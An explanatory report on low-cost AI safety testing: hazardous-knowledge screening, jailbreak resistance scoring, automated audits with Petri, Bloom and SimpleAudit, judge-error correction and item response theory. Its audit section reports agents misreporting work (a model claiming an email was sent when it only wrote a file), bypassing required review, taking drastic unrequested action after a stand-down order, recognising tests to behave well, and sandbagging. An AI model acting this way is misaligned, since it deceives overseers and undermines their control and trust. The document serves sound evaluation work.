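The virology test is harder than WMDP but costs less to run because it is shorter, so a developer with access to it has little reason to run only WMDP.

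### The argument for skipping the expensive test

The case for cheap screening has four steps:

1. Causing the harm requires certain knowledge.
2. The test measures that knowledge.
3. The model does badly on the test, so it lacks the knowledge.
4. The model therefore can't give much help with the harm, and the developer can skip the costly test.

In biology, causing harm largely requires the knowledge being tested. The reanalysis of the laboratory trial is good evidence for this, since participants failed at a step where the models lacked the right answer. Sceptics often reply that hands-on skill matters more than facts, but Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. This dispute hardly matters for screening, which requires only that the knowledge be necessary for harm, even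 if it isn't sufficient.

The bigger weakness is that the user may already have the knowledge. A trained biologist doesn't need a model to supply facts but may want it for speed, breadth or troubleshooting. Some harms also require no specialist knowledge. A model that fails every WMDP question could still write convincing fraud emails, so the argument applies only to the field the questions cover.

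These tests measure hazardous knowledge only loosely. Of the 3,773 questions that Jin and colleagues used, 304 concern specifically hazardous topics, and the rest cover the science that someone would need to learn first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that models could answer about a third of WMDP's biology questions from the answer options alone.

These faults push scores up, which is the safer direction for a screening test, because overestimating a model's knowledge leads to an unnecessary second test. Answers that leak into training data have the same effect. WMDP has been online since 2024, and a model that has memorised it will score high and not be cleared. Leaks are harmful when the developer compares its model with an existing one, because the older model may have memorised more of the answers and set the bar too high.

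It is more dangerous for a test to understate a model's knowledge than to overstate it. A developer can train a model to forget the topics in WMDP, using a method published in the WMDP paper. The model's WMDP score may then fall to the level of guessing while related knowledge remains. To check for this, the developer needs questions that it didn't use to guide the training.

**A low score doesn't always mean that the model lacks the knowledge.** In LabBench, agents often chose the wrong next experiment but showed that they had the relevant knowledge when given a one-sentence hint. Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Jin and colleagues count an empty or unreadable reply as a wrong answer, as many scoring scripts do. Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of their biology questions right, compared with 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have known less, or a filter may have blocked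 more of its answers. A developer should count refusals separately and, if it has the weights, test a version that doesn't refuse. Too few attempts and deliberate underperformance can also lower scores.

The most serious objection concerns tools. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) treats tools and token limits as part of the system under evaluation, so a result without web search doesn't automatically apply to the same model with it. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous biology learned almost nothing about it, but they could still use such information when given it in the prompt, and a search engine could supply it that way.

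*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes ReproBAIT, the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether coding agents can rebuild specialised biology software from limited public information. Some developers withhold details of such software partly to prevent misuse. If an agent can reconstruct it anyway, a quiz on what the underlying model remembers misses much of the risk.

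If a developer lets the model search the web during the test, most multiple-choice questions become easy, and nearly every competent model scores too high to be cleared. So for a model with web access, a closed-book knowledge test can't justify skipping the other tests. The developer needs at least a few agent tasks that require using the information.

### Why a high score settles so little

A low score can clear a weak model if the steps above hold, but a high score isn't enough to show that a model is dangerous, because causing harm also requires equipment, materials, patience and someone willing to do it. For example, o3 had already outscored nearly all the virologists on troubleshooting when novices in the laboratory trial got no clear benefit from leading models.

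According to METR's account of the trial, large companies used to rely on models doing worse than experts to help rule out a risk. Once models overtook the experts on most of the benchmarks, the companies could no longer use those benchmarks to rule out risks and had to find harder tests.

Harder tests don't necessarily settle whether a model is dangerous either. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of its latest ones. In one, the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments, which it cannot have seen in training. In another, from Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra plans and carries out weeks of simulated laboratory work. OpenAI doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result on the simulated work. Two leading experts in pandemic science also tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version of the model without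 safeguards, and reported that it was weak at this. A small developer can't copy most of these tests, and it should expect a high score on a cheap test to leave open whether its model is dangerous, which would be expensive to find out.

### Do the cheap tests still clear small models?

Multiple-choice tests can probably no longer rule out dangerous biology knowledge in most general-purpose small models. When WMDP appeared, Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, got about 64% of the biology questions right, or about half after correcting for guessing with the formula above. Puri found that the model size needed for a given general benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, so a model of Zephyr's size would probably do considerably better today.

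Jin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the cheaper of DeepSeek's two V4 models, answered 83.3% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for GPT-5.5. V4-Flash is too large to run on a laptop, but many low-budget developers build on models of this class.

The virology test costs a few dollars to run. Models are more likely to score low on it, although perhaps not for long. If the model size needed for a given score also fell tenfold a year in virology, a model could match o3's early-2025 result in late 2026 with less than a fortieth of the parameters. That is a long extrapolation from general benchmarks, too weak a basis for clearing or condemning a particular model.

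Very small or narrow models that never learned much science, such as one trained only to sort customer emails, can still get a convincingly low score. So can models whose developers filtered their training data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, with about 7 billion parameters, scored close to chance on WMDP's biology questions. In both cases, the result holds only while the model has no search tool and nobody retrains it, which an open-weight developer can't guarantee.

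When multiple-choice questions can't rule out dangerous ability in hacking or AI research, agent tasks still can. A small model that repeatedly fails Cybench tasks that people finish in minutes is unlikely to break into a defended network. But the developer has to make sure that the scaffold didn't cause the failures. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 would have looked mediocre if the maintainers had tried only one scaffold.

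A question set that can no longer show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities is still useful for checking fine-tuning. A developer can run it on the base model and again on the fine-tuned one. If the biology score jumps after training on customer-service transcripts, something is wrong with the training data.

### What public benchmarks leave out

What cheap tests cover also depends on which subjects benchmark writers have chosen. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this coverage for 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with whichever it tested of the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts.

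Prandi and colleagues found no questions that tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Five questions tested autonomy, 17 tested chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge, and 31 tested hacking. More than 100,000 counted as tests of hallucination, the tendency to state false things as facts, but that number is inflated because it includes ordinary factual questions that a model might get wrong.

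The choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. The six are general tests of knowledge, reasoning, bias and truthfulness. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks as less relevant to safety, and they didn't include WMDP, which has 64 times as many hacking questions as they found. Some of the questions they counted also aren't test questions. They counted 115,700 for MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, which matches the full download. About 100,000 of those are training questions from other sources, and the test itself has 14,042.

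When *Bench-2-CoP* came out in August 2025, specialised tests already existed for the subjects it reported as missing. RE-Bench covered AI research. RepliBench, from the UK AI Security Institute, had 86 tasks on the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and moving its own weights. SHADE-Arena tested whether an agent could complete a hidden harmful task without a monitoring model detecting it. The paper's finding therefore holds for the benchmarks that companies quoted most often, but not for all public tests.

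METR has since added its trial with researchers, and *ORBIT* now tests groups of agents, another subject on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Reflection AI's safety evaluation of Beam includes a section on loss of control alongside biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. But nearly all of this work uses agent tasks or people, so a developer that can afford only question sets will still learn almost nothing about self-replication or evading oversight.

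### FUSE: three measurements in one profile

Knowledge tests don't measure whether a model will share what it knows, and refusal tests don't measure how useful its answers would be. FUSE combines the two with a test of the answers themselves. Jin and colleagues used it to compare 12 commercial models released over 41 months, on three measures:

- **Knowledge:** the model answers the 3,773 multiple-choice questions. Jin and colleagues convert its answers into an ability estimate with item response theory, a statistical model that takes account of how hard each question is.
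- **Defence:** an AI attacker tries to get forbidden help in 298 conversations of five rounds each, changing its approach according to the replies. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scores each conversation from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger resistance.
- **Harm:** the model receives 200 open-ended technical questions. Jin and colleagues record how often it doesn't comply, and the judge scores how complete and usable the other answers are.

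They report the measures side by side because adding an ability estimate to a refusal rate would produce a meaningless number. The table shows six of the models and gives each one's share of correct answers instead of its ability estimate.

| Model | Biology / chemistry correct | Defence | Did not comply | Severity when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.6% / 44.0% | 65.3 | 0% | 69.6 |
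| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.3% / 73.7% | 71.0 | 0.5% | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.6% / 74.3% | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.5% / 77.5% | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% / 79.5% | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% / 78.6% | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |

A model's knowledge doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attack. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about as much knowledge as DeepSeek-V4-Pro but resists the attacker far better. A model that resists well can still give harmful answers when it complies. Claude Opus 4.8 ties with Opus 4.5 for the best defence score, but the answers it gives when it complies have the highest severity score of all 12 models.

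Multiplying the compliance rate by the severity gives the expected harm per question. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this is 0.895 × 77.07 = 68.98, almost the same as GPT-3.5-Turbo's 69.60. DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld more answers, while GPT-3.5-Turbo answered everything, but less usefully. A developer might fix DeepSeek-V4-Pro by limiting what it knows and GPT-3.5-Turbo by teaching it to refuse. The developer most needs to know which fix a model requires, and can't tell that from the combined number.

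Three of the Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of the conversation turns, probably because a filter on Anthropic's servers blocked the text. FUSE counts an empty response as a successful refusal, which complicates the comparison. In the 76 conversations where Claude Opus 4 answered every time, its defence score was 69.4, compared with 89.9 overall. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8 still scored above 98 in conversations where they always answered. A developer that builds on a hosted model should know how much of the score depends on the provider's filter.

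The cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, also gives defence scores that are far too high. Three experts scored 50 of the conversations and gave an average defence score of about 59, while GPT-4o-mini gave 82.5. The gap was widest, about 40 points, in the conversations that GPT-4o-mini had labelled unsafe. However, it ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, with a correlation of 0.78. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores to compare models, not to measure how dangerous any one of them is.

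One model's replies to the whole FUSE test would cost about $66 at Sonnet 5.5's prices, assuming answers of about 1,000 tokens and not counting the attacker and the judge. The framework is open, but developers have to apply for the hazardous prompts. Its hacking version is still a pilot with 16 scenarios and three older models, and FUSE doesn't cover long autonomous tasks. For a small developer, its best use is probably to compare a fine-tuned model with its base model, and to have someone who knows the field grade a few dozen of the conversations by hand.

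## Which alignment tests can be run cheaply?

Most alignment tests cost little to run, but their results can be hard to trust. A model that behaves well during a test may behave differently afterwards, and the judge model that usually grades the responses makes mistakes.

### Fixed prompt sets

The cheapest tests send the model a fixed list of prompts. Four kinds of list cover the basics, and a useless model could get a perfect score on any one of them:

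| Behaviour | What the score counts | Useless model with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Share of harmful requests the model declines | Declines everything |
| Answering harmless requests | Share of innocent but alarming-sounding requests it answers | Answers everything |
| Truthfulness | Share of answers that contain nothing false | Always replies "I don't know" |
| Resisting flattery | Share of correct answers it keeps when the user disagrees | Never changes its mind |

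A developer has to test for opposite failures together, such as refusing too much and refusing too little. XSTest, a public set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception, and it also scores whether each answer is informative. A flattery test can ask a factual question, reply that the answer seems wrong, and count how often the model changes its answer. It should include cases where the first answer really was wrong, so that a model that never changes its answer also loses points.

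Training that improves one score can easily worsen another. Suppose a developer trains a customer-service model to be more cautious, and its refusal rate rises from 90% to 98% on harmful requests, but also from 5% to 30% on innocent requests that sound alarming. If 100,000 requests include 100 of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, the new version refuses eight more harmful requests and 250 more innocent ones. That trade may be good for a chemistry assistant but terrible for a pharmacy's help desk.

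TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and a model that has memorised it looks more honest than it is, so leaked questions do more damage here than in WMDP. A developer can guard against this by writing about fifty new prompts based on its own product. At the lengths and prices assumed earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, running and grading 800 prompts costs about $14.

None of these sets measures how well a model's refusals hold up against someone trying to get around them, so that needs a separate test.

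### How an automated audit works

A single prompt also can't show how a model behaves ten messages into a conversation with a lonely or persistent user. Automated auditing uses one AI model to hold such conversations with another. The best-known free tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the documentation from the non-profit that now maintains it, describes the procedure:

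1. A person writes a seed instruction, usually about a paragraph long. One built-in seed tells the auditor to play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it.
2. An auditor model invents the details, writes the tested model's standing instructions and sends the first message.
3. The two models converse for up to 30 turns. If the tested model uses a tool, such as email, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.
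4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as flattery and deception, citing the messages that support each score.
5. A person looks through the scores and reads the worrying transcripts.

Petri explores many behaviours briefly, while Bloom, a companion tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, measures one in depth. A person describes the behaviour, and the evaluating model works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios, plays them through with the tested model and grades the results. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Petri's handover to Meridian Labs in May 2026 came with Petri 3.0, which lets users adjust the auditor and the tested model separately. Bloom now works inside Petri, and PyPI's *recent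 updates for petri-bloom* (2026) lists version 0.2.2, from April.

To test Bloom, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as growing steadily more cheerful, and ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its ordinary counterpart. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from reading the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

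The researchers also graded 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's had a correlation of 0.75. Those correlations are probably a little too high, since the researchers had refined the grading instructions by looking at these models' mistakes.

The choice of auditor can change the result a lot. When GPT-5 was the auditor, the model whose cheerfulness grew scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points under other auditors. When Gupta and colleagues varied how hard the evaluating model reasoned, the ranking of the tested models shifted considerably, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased towards itself. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found that an auditor's results can also depend on the background material it receives.

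 Anyone comparing two models should therefore keep the auditor, judge, seeds and settings the same for both.

### What an audit costs

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest published prices. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, a Petri audit cost between $0.83 (for Gemini 3.5 Flash) and $1.53 (for GPT-5.5). At those prices, 170 seeds would cost about $140 to $260. The prices exclude the judge, and the researchers switched off rewinding, so a default audit may cost more. Meridian Labs suggests starting with one group of seeds, such as those on flattery, and a limit of five audits.

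A cheaper tool, SimpleAudit, can run entirely on a developer's own hardware. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues built it (*When No Benchmark Exists*, 2026) for organisations such as Norwegian public agencies, which may have no safety benchmark in their own language and may not be allowed to send data to an outside company. On the same eight scenarios, SimpleAudit used an average of 422,000 tokens per run and Petri used 717,000. A SimpleAudit run would cost about $1.44 if every role used Sonnet 5.5.

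To validate SimpleAudit's scores, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies whose refusals they had removed. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a run of an ordinary model scored higher than a run of an altered one at least 89% of the time. This shows that SimpleAudit can detect missing refusals, but not that it can detect flattery or deception.

Single runs were noisy, with one run of an ordinary model typically landing 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale. The average of nine runs landed within 0.9 points of the ten-run average, but this understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If runs vary independently, a ten-run average is probably off by closer to three points. Small differences between models are therefore weak evidence that the models really differ, even after ten runs.

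The researchers then compared two 27-billion-parameter models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored six points higher overall and failed severely in 15.3% of cases, compared with 22.8% for Gemma. But in the language category it failed severely more often than Gemma, so an agency that cared mostly about language might reasonably choose Gemma.

| Test | Equipment | Approximate cost in tokens |
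|---|---|---|
| 400 fixed prompts | Laptop | $7 |
| SimpleAudit, eight scenarios, ten runs | Laptop, or a workstation with no outside connection | $14 |
| Bloom, 100 short conversations | Laptop | $18 |
| Petri, 170 seeds | Laptop | $140–$260, plus the judge |

The first three figures assume Sonnet 5.5 in every role. Bloom's figure is a guess based on SimpleAudit's cost per conversation. A laptop is enough when the models run on someone else's servers. A developer who keeps everything in-house needs a machine with enough memory for the judge and auditor as well as the tested model. Compressed to about four bits per parameter, a 35-billion-parameter model takes up roughly 20 gigabytes and a 122-billion-parameter model roughly 70.

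### Agents that overstep or misreport

Audits can also test whether agents do more than anyone asked or report work they never did. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran about 148 audits on each model, first with ordinary Petri and then with a version that made the scenarios more realistic. The table shows how many audits scored at least 5 out of 10 for the behaviour.

| Model | Behaviour | Ordinary audits | More realistic audits |
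|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Drastic action that nobody requested | 13 (9%) | 5 (3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Misreporting its work or skipping required steps | 11 (7%) | 17 (11%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Misreporting its work or skipping required steps | 5 (3%) | 14 (9%) |

In one audit, Opus 4.8 told a director that a compliance notice had gone to two named people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. In another, it emailed a vice-president directly, even though its instructions required a manager to review reports to senior staff. The ordinary versions of these scenarios were too short or had too few tools for such failures to occur.

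GPT-5.5 improved for a different reason. In an ordinary audit, it monitored a power station and found evidence that managers were hiding excess emissions. It alerted the regulator, obeyed a director's order to stand down, and then sent a second alert when a false report was about to go out. In the realistic version, the plant had broken no limit and a manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one authorised alert and left the rest to management. Because it never faced the same temptation, the realistic version can't show whether it would have acted differently.

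These percentages don't predict how often an agent will misbehave in real use, because the seeds are meant to provoke misbehaviour. The judges' scores also differed for some of that misbehaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17 of the realistic audits at 5 or more for Opus 4.8 putting a user's wishes above its instructions, while Claude Opus 5 scored none above 4.

A small team can run all of these audits on one machine because the auditor simulates the email server or the power station. To test coding agents, the team can add the Dish extension. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes how Dish runs the agent in its real scaffold, such as Claude Code, inside a Docker container that isolates the agent from the rest of the computer.

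Testing for false claims of success needs a different set-up, because a judge reading a transcript may not be able to tell whether the code works. Gupta and colleagues warn against using Bloom for this. A simpler method is to give the agent a broken program to fix in a container, run the program's tests afterwards, and count the cases where the agent reported success but the tests failed.

### How a judge's mistakes distort the result

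A cheap judge can miss many severe failures. Gautam and colleagues used GPT-5's grades as the reference and found that a judge with 4 billion parameters passed 44% of the severe failures or marked them as minor. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters did so about 10% of the time. When GPT-5 graded the transcripts again, its new grades differed this much from its original ones in 4% of cases. Since GPT-5 isn't a human expert, all of these judges may share mistakes that the comparison can't reveal.

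Even a strong general model can be a poor judge of a particular behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues had a person rate 65 transcripts for how clearly the model showed that it knew it was being tested. Opus 5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the person's when it graded all of Petri's dimensions at once, and 0.82 when it graded only this one. GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.25, even when it graded one dimension at a time. RAND reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automated graders on open-ended answers, though they cost several orders of magnitude less than human graders.

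A judge's errors are especially misleading when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent misreports its work in 50 of 1,000 transcripts, and the judge flags 40 of those (80%) along with 95 of the 950 honest ones (10%). The agent then appears to misreport its work 13.5% of the time instead of 5%, and 95 of the 135 flags are false alarms.

If the developer knows the judge's error rates, it can undo the distortion with a formula that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

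true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, the true rate of 5%. In practice, the developer has to estimate the error rates from human-graded transcripts, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes. A random sample of 200 would contain only about ten real cases of misreporting. If the judge caught eight of those ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

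It's better to read 100 flagged transcripts and 100 unflagged ones. In this example, about 30 of the flagged transcripts and perhaps one of the unflagged ones would be real cases. The corrected rate is 0.135 × 0.30 + 0.865 × 0.01 = 0.049, or about 5%. The plausible range is roughly 3% to 9%, which is still wide but excludes the judge's 13.5%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged transcripts, where each miss in the sample represents nearly nine in the full set.

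Reading 200 transcripts at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. At $25 an hour, that would cost around $420, more than twice the roughly $180 needed to generate and grade 1,000 short conversations. The person reading them shouldn't know which model wrote a transcript or how the judge scored it.

A developer that compares two models needs hand-graded transcripts from both, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reusing one model's error rates for another can make the worse model look better. Suppose a second agent misreports 8% of the time but writes more plainly, so the judge wrongly flags only 4% of its honest transcripts. The judge flags about 10.1% of all its transcripts. Correcting that figure with the first agent's error rates gives an estimate of 0.1%, which makes the less honest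 agent look almost perfect.

### Models that recognise the test

Correcting the judge doesn't help if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Researchers can measure this evaluation awareness in two ways. They can count how often the model's reasoning or replies mention that it may be in a test, but this misses unstated suspicion. Or they can show the model a test transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. This shows whether the model can tell them apart when prompted, but not whether it was suspicious during the test.

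In late 2025, Gupta and colleagues found that four of 16 leading models (three Claude models and Grok 4) repeatedly expressed suspicions that they were being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which some models did so in 17% to 21% of audits. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' own comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit as the more realistic of two transcripts only 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only 1%. A model that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the audit about half the time.

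Weaker models may be worse at telling audits from real conversations, which would help many small developers. In a related experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the audit for the real conversation 66% of the time, yet it voiced more suspicion than two stronger Claude models did. Counting a small model's remarks about being tested may therefore be a poor way to measure whether it can spot a test.

Artificial scenarios make it easier for models to recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) separates clues that are part of the situation and that the test may need, such as an agent with unusual authority, from avoidable clues left by a careless simulation, such as an implausible user or inconsistent tool results. Anthropic rewrote its seed instructions and added a filter that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. These changes cut the awareness scores of Claude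 models by a median of 47%. Some models then misbehaved less, apparently because the opportunity to misbehave had become too subtle for them to notice. Evaluators should therefore check that the model noticed the opportunity before they count a clean audit as good behaviour.

In the more thorough method from Ahlqvist and colleagues, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, and copies of the tested model criticise them and choose the most realistic. With this method, Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 26% of the time, up from 10%, but each audit cost $19 to $34, or 18 to 29 times as much as before. For $1,000, a developer could run roughly 30 to 50 of these audits or several hundred ordinary ones.

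The models also behaved differently in the realistic audits. In an ordinary audit, a user recited a dozen nutrition myths and insulted Sonnet 4.6, and the model corrected every myth. In the realistic version, the user mildly complained that an answer felt unfair, and the model dropped its most likely explanation and offered comfort. Sonnet may have behaved better in the ordinary audit because it recognised the test, but gentle pressure from a sympathetic user may also be harder to resist than insults.

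### Replaying real conversations

Replaying real conversations avoids many of the clues that can reveal a simulation to the model. The developer takes a stored conversation, removes personal details, cuts it off just before one of the model's replies and asks the new model to continue. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, OpenAI used this method and found that models suspected a test about as often as they did in ordinary use. Replaying 1,000 conversations on Sonnet 5.5 costs about $30 before grading if each has 10,000 tokens of history and the model writes 1,000 more.

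For ordinary chat, this remedy is cheap and works well. It works less well for agents, because the files and websites from the original session may no longer exist once the new model does something different. The tester then has to simulate them, which reintroduces clues that the session is a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real coding sessions and simulated the rest. Even with the better of the researchers' two methods, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 judged the real session more realistic than the audit over 80% of the time.

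*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions to see whether an agent does more than the user asked, then checks whether the continuation looks less realistic than the original session.

Replay also usually misses rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including a case. One way around this is to add a test question to the end of a real conversation, as a method called LURE does, so that the difficult situation follows a genuine history.

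A developer also needs conversations to replay, and permission to use them. A developer with no users yet can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, but these may be very different from the requests its own product will get.

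## How few questions are enough?

The number of questions needed depends on what the developer wants to show. A few dozen can often rank a group of models almost correctly. Showing that a model fails on fewer than one request in 1,000 takes about 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a single failure. Most research on shorter tests is about ranking models, so a developer can't rely on the small question counts in that research to support a claim about how often a model fails.

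### Item response theory

Many items in a safety test reveal almost nothing, because nearly every model passes them or nearly every model fails them. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational and psychological testing, puts a number on how useful each item is. In its most common form, the probability that a model passes an item is

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

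θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test usually means its tendency to respond safely. *b* is the item's difficulty, and a model with θ = *b* has a 50% chance of passing. *a* is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. If *a* = 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 88% of the time and a model one unit below passes 12% of the time. If *a* = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a pass or a fail says much less about which model gave the answer.

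The information in one answer is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). At matched difficulty, where *P* = 0.5, an item with *a* = 2 gives 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information. An item with *a* = 0.5 gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 units, so 16 of these give as much information as one item with *a* = 2. But an item with a high *a* is only useful when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. If the model's ability is two units above the difficulty of the *a* = 2 item, *P* rises to 0.98 and the information drops to 0.07, about the same as the *a* = 0.5 item gives at matched difficulty.

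Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). Reaching a standard error of 0.5 takes four sharp, well-matched items or 64 of the blunt ones.

Someone first has to estimate *a* and *b* for every item from the answers of many other models. This step, called calibration, can easily cost more than a small developer would ever save, so in practice the developer needs a calibration that somebody else has published.

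### How adaptive testing works

With a calibrated set of items, the developer can let each answer determine the next question:

1. Start with an average ability, θ = 0.
2. Give the model the unused item that carries the most information at the current estimate of θ.
3. Score the answer and update the estimate.
4. Repeat until the money runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Suppose every item has *a* = 2 and abilities follow a standard normal distribution. The model passes an item with *b* = 0, and its ability estimate rises to 0.52. It then fails an item with *b* = 0.5, and the estimate falls to 0.16. Further items change the estimate less and less, and the test wastes little money on items far too easy or too hard for the model.

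The developer can also use a short, fixed test of questions that are informative for most models. This is a little less efficient but simpler to run. It also suits comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, because both answer the same questions.

### Shortening six safety benchmarks

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on six public safety benchmarks. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated the items on the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. The table shows how many adaptive items it took to reach a correlation of 0.90, and the correlation reached with the same number of random items.

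| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 (harmful requests in 314 categories) | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team (attacks written by people) | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (quick screening prompts) | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
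| WMDP, biology part | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (multiple choice) | 11,435 | Not reached by 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Adaptive testing can work with as few as six of AIR-Bench's 5,694 items, but about 50 random items did as well as 50 adaptive ones. At the prices used earlier for Claude Sonnet 5.5, running and grading the whole benchmark would cost about $98, 50 items about 86 cents, and six items about 10 cents. Using 50 random items therefore gives a developer nearly all of the saving, and choosing six adaptively would save only another 76 cents. Adaptive testing makes more sense when each answer needs a human grader, or when a developer tests hundreds of versions of a model during training.

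On HarmBench, adaptive choice had no advantage. On SafetyBench it was ahead of random choice at 19 items (0.71 against 0.46), but it never reached 0.90, which random choice did at about 556 items. The most likely reason is poor calibration. Spagliardi and colleagues had answers from only 29 models on SafetyBench, so after holding out ten they were estimating 22,870 item parameters from 19 models. With so few models, some items seem by chance to distinguish well between models, and an adaptive test picks those items.

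A rank correlation of 0.90 also leaves room for many small ranking errors. If the first and second models in a list of ten swap places, as do the third and fourth, and so on, every model is in the wrong place, but the correlation with the original order is still 0.94. A test this accurate can tell a very safe model from an unsafe one, but it may not show whether fine-tuning made a model slightly less safe.

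### Three traits instead of one

The formula above assumes that each model has a single ability, which is doubtful for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 192 models and eight benchmarks. A single trait explained only 47% of the differences in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while three traits explained 77%. The paper calls these traits refusal strictness, truthfulness, and contextual harm.

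The benchmarks for refusal strictness include HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. The fixed prompt sets showed the same trade-off between refusing too much and too little. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness. An average over all eight benchmarks would therefore combine unrelated properties, and a developer could raise the average by making the model refuse more.

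Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of three traits and checked how well each test reproduced the ranking of held-out models. The fixed test did much better than random items for truthfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.67. For the other two traits it did slightly better, with 0.94 compared with 0.90 and 0.89 compared with 0.87.

For several individual benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough. On the refusal benchmarks HarmBench, OR-Bench-Hard and SORRY-Bench, ten adaptive items predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones and gave rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. With 50 items, random choice predicted the score at least as well as adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

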